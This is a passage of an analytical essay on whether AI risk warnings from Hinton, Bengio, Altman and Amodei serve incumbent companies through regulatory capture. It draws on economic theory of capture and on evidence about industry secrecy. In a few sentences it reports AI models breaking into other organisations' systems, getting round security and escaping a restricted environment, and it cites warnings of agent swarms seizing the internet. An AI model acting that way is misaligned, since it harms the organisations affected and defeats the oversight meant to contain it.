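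Neither argument justifies hiding risk information from auditors, who can read test results under a confidentiality agreement without publishing anything that would help an attacker. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI quoted its Charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce its ordinary publishing while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". It did both with GPT-2, and some of what it shared was unflattering. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning of AI's dangers. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024) summarises their complaint in its headline. If the employees were right, the companies were withholding information that their own argument for secrecy does not justify withholding.

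### Who decides what is too dangerous

OpenAI alone decided that GPT-2 was too risky to release, which outside researchers could study it, and when the risk had become acceptable. Critics see this as the main problem with the companies' case, because it lets a few firms judge who may hold a technology that affects everybody. Under an early plan, five people would have made such judgments at OpenAI. In June 2015 Altman proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires govern the new laboratory and decide what counted as using its technology "for the good of the world" whenever that wasn't obvious.

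Meta's supporters said releasing its Llama 2 model in July 2023 would stop a few powerful companies from acting as gatekeepers (Fortune, 2023). LeCun called the closed laboratories' attitude "incredibly arrogant" in an interview that The Decoder summarised. One can accept this objection without doubting anyone's honesty, because well-meaning executives can misjudge a risk and people outside the company have little means of correcting them.

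Mint's *DeepMind chief defends AI warning* (2023) reported that Hassabis publicly rejected the suggestion that he and others were playing up existential risk, within days of LeCun's post accusing him of corporate lobbying. Hassabis has since said that there may be a safe way to build AI, as LeCun believes, but that nobody yet knows what it is. Even if LeCun found it, Hassabis argues, other people could still build AI unsafely. He raised a similar problem about open models with Axios (2025): "How do you stop bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends?" In the same interview he called Google a "huge proponent of open science and open source", so he was not rejecting openness in general.

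His reply is a good answer to anyone who is confident that AI will turn out fine, but it doesn't show that the companies should be the judges. If the danger is that half the world might build AI badly, Google cannot remove it by keeping its own weights private. Hassabis seems to agree, since he told Axios that rules would have to be international and that governments, academics and civil society should all take part.

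The companies answer the charge of arrogance by saying that they don't want to be the only judges and have asked for outside oversight. In 2019 OpenAI suggested that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and Hassabis called for a standards body in July 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). But the oversight they offer as proof of humility may be the same regulation that critics call a moat.

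*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that independent auditors examine a model during a staged release, and that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for publishing embarrassing findings. The board would take decisions about early access away from the company that built the model, without giving that company any say over what its rivals may build.

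## The reply from safety advocates outside the companies

The companies can't easily clear themselves of the charge, because anything they say in their defence may be self-serving too. Safety advocates who warn of catastrophe but don't work for a company that builds frontier models are better placed to answer it.

### Hinton, Bengio and the age of the worry

When Ng accused large technology companies of creating the fear of extinction, Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. In a post that Business Insider quotes, he called his departure a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory". He had given a similar reason when he left in May 2023. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying that he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted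 very responsibly".

Hinton later qualified the story. In an interview published in December 2025, he said he had always planned to retire at 75 and "was leaving Google anyway". *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) also quotes him as saying that he "didn't leave Google just to speak freely" but had timed his departure so he could talk to the *New York Times* on 1 May.

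So Hinton did not sacrifice his job to issue the warning, and his departure is weaker evidence of conviction than it first seemed. But it is still evidence against Ng's view. If companies were spreading the fear for their own benefit, we would not expect a famous scientist to wait until he had no employer before voicing it, or to say at 77 that warning about it was his mission in life.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, writes a dialogue with a sceptic, who finally asks whether the whole discussion is hype that serves "a clique of AI experts and a small group of companies". Without vouching for anyone's motives, Bengio replies that superhuman AI might be decades away, and he hopes it is, but researchers could well find the missing pieces within ten years. He mentions that more than 100 professors signed the Center for AI Safety's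 statement. He also accepts part of the critics' case, warning that safety policies must not "magnify an already unfair concentration of power". In November 2023 he called such concentration "the number two problem" after existential risk, according to Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), and said governments should listen to independent voices as well as technology companies.

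Bengio got the argument for existential risk from a student and another academic, as he told the journalist Garrison Lovely in the autumn of 2023 in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. About a decade earlier he had supervised a master's student, David Krueger, who was very concerned about the risk, but Bengio had paid little attention. In 2019 he read a book on the subject by Stuart Russell and began to see that controlling an AI smarter than people might be difficult. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then worked better than he had expected, and he cut his estimate of the time left before superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20. A company's products did make the risk urgent to him, but their performance was a good reason to change his mind, whatever the company's executives were telling senators.

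The worry is older than any of these companies. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and that less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. Almost six years before ChatGPT, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) named ten researchers as examples of respectable people who took the subject seriously. It listed six under universities or research institutes, including Hinton, although he also worked at Google by then. The other four were at IBM, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

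The fear is too old for companies to have invented it to sell or protect chatbots, but a company can still take up an old fear because it has become useful. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023), the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, makes this more careful accusation. It says that people such as Hinton and Bengio are serious and mean what they say, but argues that a powerful technology elite boosts their message. Hinton's departure and Turing's prediction don't rebut this accusation, because a company's lobbyists could cite both for their own purposes even if both are what they appear to be.

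Some later warnings have been directed at the companies themselves. In September 2026 a researcher quit Anthropic and said that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Other prominent figures backed the warning the next day. One of them, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Such warnings would be odd marketing for a company that presents itself as careful, even if one could argue that they flatter Anthropic by implying that its products are immensely powerful.

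### What the advocates ask for

If the independent advocates were in effect working for the companies, their recommendations would probably suit the companies, and on secrecy they partly do. In the FAQ, Bengio proposed limiting access to large general-purpose systems that people could turn into weapons. Developers would withhold the weights of these systems and some of "the important engineering tricks" that make them work. OpenAI's policy towards GPT-4 hardly went further.

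The difference is in who would hold the secrets, since Bengio wanted neutral international organizations to develop the most powerful systems. He suggested a mixture of the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory, and wanted everyone to share in the profits. He told Lovely that deliberately building an AI able to overpower people and pursue its own interests should be a crime, like cloning a human being. VentureBeat reported that in October 2023 he, Hinton and 22 others proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

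In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in July 2024, Bengio wrote that releasing the weights of then-current models might do more good than harm, because academics could study them and they did not yet seem powerful enough to be catastrophic. He expected the balance to change as models improved, and asked whether chief executives or elected governments should decide when it had. He also wrote that governments could force the companies to give outsiders a role in running them, and to let trustworthy researchers examine their code under controls that stopped anyone from taking a copy.

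An executive protecting a market lead would not ask for a law that handed the company's most valuable work to an international agency, so these proposals are good evidence that Bengio isn't just repeating what the companies want. However, he can't make a government adopt all of them. A government might restrict open weights, which it can do alone, but never create the international body, which needs a treaty. The incumbents would then keep their models and face fewer competitors. LeCun complained of this kind of inadvertent help, which even an independent advocate can give.

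Bengio also rejected the related charge that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. He compared it to telling people to ignore future sea levels because climate change is already causing droughts. He thought attention to existential risk was speeding up the regulation of present harms, and cited declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. That was a reasonable reading of 2023, but it looks weaker now that Trump has revoked Biden's executive order. In 2024 Bengio wrote that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe. He replied that those worried about catastrophe and those worried about present harms both want governments to oversee AI, and that their quarrel makes either group less likely to succeed.

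### Executives who dismiss the danger

In December 2024 Lovely collected what executives at the richest technology companies had said about the risk of extinction, and found that most of them dismissed it. If fear of extinction is good for the industry, these companies should be spreading it.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI matching human abilities, or doing so quickly. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018 and was still optimistic five years later. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told a journalist in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

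Lovely also quotes a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner with LeCun and two other Facebook employees to persuade Musk that his fears about superintelligence were misguided. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. Like Ng, he evidently thought the warnings would bring regulation, but he expected it to hurt his company.

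Altman's public tone had meanwhile softened. In February 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and the only risk he named in a September 2024 blog post was disruption to jobs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25% in October 2023, but told an interviewer in November 2024 that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". If the executives had invented the danger for commercial reasons, it is strange that they said less about it as their companies grew and had more to protect.

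The pattern has exceptions. Nadella also said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks after a Senate hearing where, by Lovely's account, he had not mentioned extinction. Google's leaders disagreed. Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had signed the extinction statement, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a summit in Paris that the biggest risk "could be missing out", according to *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

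A bigger problem is that the charge is mainly about three specialist laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and a survey of other companies can't show what those laboratories gain from fear. Nvidia profits from selling chips to as many customers as possible, and Meta gave its models away, so both had reasons to play down the danger whether or not it was real. One of Lovely's readers raised this objection, and Lovely agreed that the case for hype was "strongest" for the three laboratories. Altman's change of tone also has a less flattering explanation. A new company might exaggerate the danger to attract money and talent, then play it down once it was rich and governments had begun to draft laws. The survey is therefore good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it provides little evidence about LeCun's narrower charge.

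In 2026 the laboratories' leaders began to sound alarmed again. Amodei warned in September that unless companies spent longer on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents, programs that act on their own, could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. He called for slower development in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", less than two years after saying that slowing down was the last thing he wanted. ABC7 reported that Altman agreed progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Later that month both men urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI, according to Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. At the end of November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that they "would rather never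 build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Safety advocates can therefore no longer argue that the laboratories lose interest in the danger as they grow. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help Anthropic stay in front. But Altman and Musk, who were behind, also welcomed the proposal, and neither had an obvious reason to want Anthropic's lead preserved, although all three might gain from holding back newcomers. The warnings also followed a summer in which Anthropic,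 OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' computer systems or found ways around their security. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another agent escaped from a restricted environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". The timing of the warnings therefore probably does not show whether the executives were frightened by these events or saw a chance to use them.

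### How much a speaker's interest matters

The remaining reply is that a person's stake in a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. Most people accept this in principle, but it leaves open how much to discount a warning from someone who might profit from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is one way to think about this. The numbers below are only illustrative.

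Suppose someone starts out believing that there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is serious. The head of an AI company then warns that it is. He has something to gain from regulation, so he might well say this in any case: the chance that he issues the warning is 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.4 if it is not. In 1,000 imaginary cases, the risk would be serious in 100, and he would warn in 60 of those. It would not be serious in the other 900, and he would warn in 360 of them. The chance that the risk is serious, given that he has warned, is

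60 / (60 + 360) = 0.14, or about 14%.

Now suppose the warning comes from someone with nothing to gain. This person is a little less likely to speak up if the risk is serious, with a probability of 0.5, but much less likely to do so if it isn't, with a probability of 0.1. The same 1,000 cases contain 50 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, so the result is

50 / (50 + 90) = 0.36, or about 36%.

The executive's warning has raised the probability that the risk is serious only slightly, from 10% to 14%. His interest in giving the warning weakens it as evidence but doesn't show that it is false. The warning would be worthless as evidence only if he were equally likely to give it whether or not the risk was serious, and it would count against the danger only if he were more likely to give it when the risk wasn't serious. Treating Altman's or Amodei's warnings as evidence that AI is harmless is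 a mistake.

The same rule applies to people who have an interest in denying the danger. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang said in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. If the probability that he would say this is 0.95 when the risk isn't serious and 0.8 when it is, his denial lowers the probability of a serious risk from 10% to about 8.6%. The denial is weak evidence because a seller of AI chips would probably make it even if the risk were serious.

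The advocates' case assumes that disinterested people like Hinton and Bengio would rarely give a false alarm, but people can have interests other than money. The essay on Schneier on Security suggests that they are "deeply invested" in the idea that their creations have no limits. If that raised the chance of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.25, their warning would bring the probability to about 18%, not much more than the executive's did. Some advocates also have financial ties to the companies or their backers.

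One also can't simply add up the scientists who have spoken out. Hinton and Bengio have worked on the same problems for decades and know each other's arguments, so the second warning adds less evidence than the first. People also hear about the scientists who are worried but seldom about those who aren't. In 2023 Bengio guessed, with a laugh, that about 5% of machine-learning researchers paid attention to existential risk. An expert's silence is also evidence. With the numbers above, one disinterested warning combined with one disinterested silence gives about 24% instead of 36%. Surveys handle this better than a list of famous names because they include people who never volunteered an opinion. In one from December 2023, which Bengio cites, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the level of extinction. Those respondents had mixed interests too, since alarm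 makes their field look important but may also bring restrictions on their work.

All of this concerns how much to trust a speaker, which matters less when one can check the argument directly. MIRI made a similar point in 2017, when it answered objections to the case for AI risk separately from objections to the kind of people who believed it, and observed that surface appearances are useful only to a point. Bengio's FAQ invites readers to do the checking themselves. It asks for the probability that within ten years a mid-sized company will be able to afford to build superhuman AI (A), that someone will then tell such a system to do something catastrophic (B), that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it dangerously independent (C), and that existing defences will protect people if either happens (D). The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

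A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D).

A reader who gave even odds to A, B and C and 90% to D would get 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or just under 4%. Ng's calculation for the Senate gave one in ten million. The two men were estimating somewhat different things, since Ng left out people who use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, but their results differ mainly because Ng thought each step towards disaster very unlikely. Knowing who pays them would not help decide which assumptions are better.

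Some claims are harder to check from outside. When Amodei says what a swarm of agents might do within a year, he may be drawing on tests of models that only Anthropic has seen. His own interest matters most in cases like this, because people have to rely on his word. This is another reason to object when companies withhold information about risks, since a company that wants the public to believe its warnings needs to let someone else examine the evidence.

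### Regulatory capture as a slogan

Safety advocates also argue that the accusation itself can serve companies that want to avoid regulation. A company that openly opposes a rule won't persuade many people, since the public expects companies to dislike rules. It may do better to call the rule a plot by its competitors, because this appeals to people who distrust big business and would otherwise support regulation. Some advocates call this tactic reverse regulatory capture.

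Bengio made this argument in 2024 without using the term. He wrote that opponents of regulation often have a financial or personal interest in speeding up AI, and that the technology lobby had "deflected or watered down" proposed laws in many countries. He compared the companies to fossil-fuel producers, who profit from a risk while other people suffer the harm. The industry does fight safety laws. In 2024, for example, several large companies opposed California's SB 1047.

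Huang's statements in September 2026 fit the description well, because he accused others of a hidden interest while recommending a policy that would benefit the company he runs. He said AI leaders who warn of disaster "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong 2026, in Fortune). In the same round of interviews, he urged governments to rely on existing laws and not pass new ones for AI.

But this counter-accusation is also about motives, so it has the same weakness as the original. Huang's interest doesn't show that he is wrong about Amodei. The counter-accusation also doesn't apply to critics with no chips or models to sell, such as Kapoor and Narayanan at Princeton. And both accusations could be true, since one company might want a licensing law to keep out rivals while another complains of regulatory capture to avoid being regulated at all.

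The rules an accuser would accept help show whether regulatory capture is the real objection. Howard and Ng both objected to licences but were willing to require disclosure, so neither was against every rule. There is less reason to think capture is the real objection when someone finds it in each new bill, however mild. People who fear capture also need not want weaker regulation. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and for that reason doesn't want Amodei's industry to police itself.

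## The view that sincere warnings can still serve incumbents

LeCun told Hinton and Bengio that they were helping corporate lobbyists without meaning to. Economists have had theories of how that could happen since the 1970s. Under these theories, the scientists and executives may all believe their own warnings, and the resulting rules may still protect the companies that already lead the market.

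### Why an industry might want regulation

Governments have a power to coerce that companies lack. Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* lists four favours that an industry might seek from this power: money, control over who enters the market, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought an industry would usually prefer control over entry to money, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained limits on imported oil that cost the country $5 billion a year or more. He reckoned that half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but the refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

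His trucking example is the most useful for AI. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Heavy trucks damage roads, so the limits had an honest purpose. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't change how much it damages the road, so road damage can't explain the difference, but the railways' interest can.

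Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler overstated his case. Within a few years of his article, the American government removed many controls on airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. They also object that he assumed a rule that helps an industry must hurt the public, when one rule can help both.

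### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler focused mainly on people who stand to gain from a rule. The economist Bruce Yandle also considered people who campaign for one on principle. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, intending to teach the regulators economics. He was surprised to find that companies didn't always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

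In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut. Regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer. Nobody has to lie or conspire, and the theory does not depend on whether the Baptists are right about drinking.

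Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* gives a strong version of the theory, in which a regulation needs the support of both groups to emerge and last. If that is right, every safety law that survives, good or bad, will have some company behind it, so finding the company proves very little about whether the law is good.

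Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the theory to AI in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). According to SiliconANGLE (2023), his Baptists were the people spreading what he considered a moral panic about AI, and his bootleggers were those taking advantage of it. Aktagon's summary of the essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), describes the bootleggers as opportunists who profit from restrictions on AI.

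Andreessen went further than Yandle. He wrote that he would question the Baptists' motives too, and he called the fear of extinction a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code and doesn't want anything. Neither claim follows from Yandle's theory, which holds equally well if the Baptists are honest and correct. The second claim is also weak, because a program needn't be alive to do damage while carrying out a task, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face.

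The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is closer to Yandle's view. It grants that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. But it argues that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules directly. That goes too far, for the reason Carrigan and Coglianese gave. Consumers may face the same higher prices either way, but if the advocates are right about the danger, the rules also give consumers some protection from it.

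Critics who use the theory describe Hinton, Bengio and non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety as the Baptists, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the bootleggers. This division is awkward because one person can be both. Hassabis and Amodei warn of catastrophe and also run laboratories that might gain from rules meant to prevent it, and they may not know themselves how much each motive influences them.

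Bootleggers profit from Sunday closing laws by breaking them while the bars obey. An AI company that supports licensing expects to get a licence, so it is more like a hotel that supports Sunday closing because hotels are exempt. A sincere Baptist would want the hotel bar closed too, and a sincere safety advocate should want a rule to bind the leading laboratories at least as tightly as anyone else, since they build the most powerful models. A company that only wanted an advantage would support the clauses that burden others and resist those that burden itself. One can check this by comparing a company's statements on different parts of the same bill.

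Sincere arguments for openness can be as useful to a business as sincere arguments for safety. In the analogy, the bar owners lose a day's trade, and they too can find principled allies. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and many academics and programmers defend open models because they believe in them. Wei and colleagues cite both Andreessen and LeCun as examples of people whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

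### How a rule can cost rivals more

A company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a safety law requires every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on audits and paperwork. That would be 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million a year, but 0.05% for one that takes in $10 billion.

Whether the large company gains depends on how many small competitors close. Suppose each company kept a tenth of its revenue as profit before the law. The small company's $5 million profit disappears, and it closes. The large company's profit falls from $1 billion to $995 million. If all the small company's customers switch to the large one, it gains $50 million in revenue and $5 million in profit, which only offsets what the law cost it. If ten such companies close and their customers all switch, the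 large company ends up $45 million ahead, and it no longer has to worry that one of the ten will grow.

Some laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million. With that exemption, the small company pays nothing, and the large company loses its advantage over it. The large company keeps some advantage over mid-sized rivals, because a company just above the threshold pays 1% of its revenue, twenty times the large company's rate, but 1% is unlikely to drive anyone out of business.

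We can't infer much about an incumbent's motives from its acceptance of an exemption for start-ups. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8%. An incumbent may accept an exemption out of public spirit, or because it has concluded that the bill won't pass without one.

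An economist at an American think tank gave Wei and colleagues another reason to doubt that compliance costs matter, saying that talk of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. In the economist's example, compliance would add $5 million, or 0.5%, to that bill. This is a good argument when the rule requires paperwork and the rival is building a frontier model.

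Exempting start-ups doesn't help when the law imposes a duty that can't be met by spending money. Suppose the law also requires developers above the threshold to monitor every copy of a model and shut it down if it proves dangerous. A company whose model runs only on its own servers can already do this at little extra cost. A company that has published the weights can't, however much it spends, because the copies are on other people's computers. It can obey only by keeping the weights of its future models private. Exempt start-ups would then lose free models they might have built on.

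Unlike the rule about the second railway station, this duty has an obvious safety purpose. Anyone who thinks a model could help someone start a pandemic will want a way to switch that model off. Legislators could make it possible for open developers to comply by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls, but the law would then no longer cover the copies a criminal is most likely to use.

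### Rules that are too heavy and rules that are too weak

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in *AI & Society*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture. He thinks few authors have described the problem in any detail. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, he traces the risk to the complexity of the technology, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few companies, and he expects captured rules to shut out smaller developers. His article uses what economists know about capture in general to give reasons for expecting it in AI, but it doesn't measure how much has occurred.

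Wei and colleagues went to people who follow AI policy closely. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and other non-profits, most of them American. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

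| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials, hold private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or supply the computers it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |
| Status | Rely on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
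| Media capture | Pay for articles and co-host media events | 7 |

Four experts thought donations and gifts were already important, and only one mentioned deliberate delay of official procedures. These counts don't measure how often companies use each channel or how well it works, and the sample was neither large nor random.

The interviews give little support to the charge that incumbents want heavy rules. Only three experts mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One was the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs. The other said that developers' products hadn't yet succeeded commercially, so they weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep competitors out. That reason is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have large businesses. Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, and most didn't think American AI policy had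 been captured so far.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) are also concerned about weak rules. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote that companies can reduce the cost of a law by avoiding it or by changing it. They then examine several technologies that companies present as protecting privacy, fairness or safety, and compare the companies' claims about each one with its effect on the companies' legal obligations.

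In 2018, for instance, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match the adverts people saw online with what they bought in shops. Google said that neither side could see the other's personal data. The encryption may have protected customers, and it also supported an argument that privacy law didn't apply. Yew and Judge see a similar pattern in how AI companies test for dangerous abilities. The companies describe the science of testing as "nascent", which gives governments a reason not to legislate in detail yet. They also publish their own policies, promising stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn the ground ahead of a wildfire so that it has nowhere to spread.

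Yew and Judge describe a function that safety work can serve. They don't say that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying, and they don't measure how many laws safety work has weakened. Their list also includes open-source models, because companies have used open source's association with innovation to argue for exemptions. A company can therefore use either safety or openness to fend off oversight.

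A law that makes the leading companies' existing practices compulsory can combine the two kinds of capture, burdening rivals while sparing the leaders. On their own, the two ought to look different from outside, because a company that wants to burden its rivals will ask for strict, compulsory rules, while one that wants to spare itself will offer voluntary promises. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such a law because it costs them little and forces their competitors to match them. The law could be too weak to make the leaders any safer and still be a nuisance to the companies behind them. It could also do some good if those companies had been careless.

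Capture can also affect whom a rule covers. Some interviewees said that companies had pushed for regulation of particular uses of AI rather than the general-purpose models themselves. Ng also wants rules on uses, but for different reasons. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this choice mathematically. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, one company builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist company adapts it to a particular field. In the model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the technology less safe than having no standard at all, presumably because the first company leaves more of the safety work to the second, while a suitable standard for both companies makes the technology safer and better. Real companies may behave differently, but the result is a reason for caution about treating rules on uses as a harmless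 alternative to licensing.

### Safeguards and their limits

Most of the safeguards that Wei and colleagues propose would make governments less dependent on the companies. They suggest more technical experts in government, research funding from outside the industry, stricter limits on officials who leave to work for the industry, and a chance for public-interest groups to comment before officials draft a law. They admit that consultation takes time, which matters when the technology changes quickly, and that limits on changing jobs can deprive governments of people who understand the technology. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure of lobbying would be enough, and many saw no practical remedy for officials who admire technology executives and want to be near them.

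The R Street Institute would rely on competing private organizations, such as insurers and voluntary standards bodies, which would lose money and credibility if they vouched for unsafe models. *Both eyes open* (2023) studies a related scheme with many private regulators, and suggests that companies would find it harder to capture all of them than a single public agency. But the paper says it has no solution to capture and leaves it out of its model. The R Street Institute cites credit-rating agencies as a precedent, but before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that issued them. An AI company that could choose its own regulator might also choose a lenient one.

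Dickinson would mostly avoid special laws for AI and have courts apply the general law on fraud, contracts and negligence, which AI lobbyists did not help write. This could work well when a chatbot defames someone. It offers much less protection against a catastrophe, because courts mostly award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Metcalf also reviewed proposals for preventing capture and, according to Longterm Wiki, found them insufficient or underdeveloped.

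Legislators can also write exemptions into the rules, but an exemption that prevents one kind of capture can assist the other. A researcher at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold above which models count as advanced. Both changes would help small developers and some very large ones. A legislator worried about both kinds of capture might exempt companies by size alone and require safety tests before release, which open and closed developers can both carry out. That would not settle what to do with an open model that fails the tests, since a closed developer could fix the problem by restricting access, but an open one might have to withhold the weights.

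## Evidence on why models and methods were withheld

A company that keeps something secret to prevent harm should hide more as the danger grows and publish what is harmless. It should let auditors and officials see what it keeps from the public, and it should sometimes turn away money, because some paying customers might cause harm. A company that keeps secrets to stay ahead should also hide harmless details if a rival could learn from them. It should be willing to sell access to a risky model, and it might give a model away if doing so would hurt a competitor more than itself.

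These expectations are least useful for explaining why companies keep their most valuable secrets, such as how a company trained its best model, because a company would hide those for either safety or competitive reasons. Companies can also withhold information for other reasons, such as fear of a lawsuit.

### GPT-4

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons for withholding details, but didn't say which mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, ranked competition first in two interviews published in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 launched. He told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive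 side", though he expected that to change as models became capable of doing a great deal of harm (Vincent, 2023, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He also told The Verge that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly.

Sutskever had no obvious reason to exaggerate the commercial motive, so his ranking of it above safety is probably the best evidence available on why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods. The ranking weakens both sides' arguments. OpenAI can hardly have been using safety to hide a commercial motive it openly stated, but safety was the lesser reason in the best-known case of secrecy about methods.

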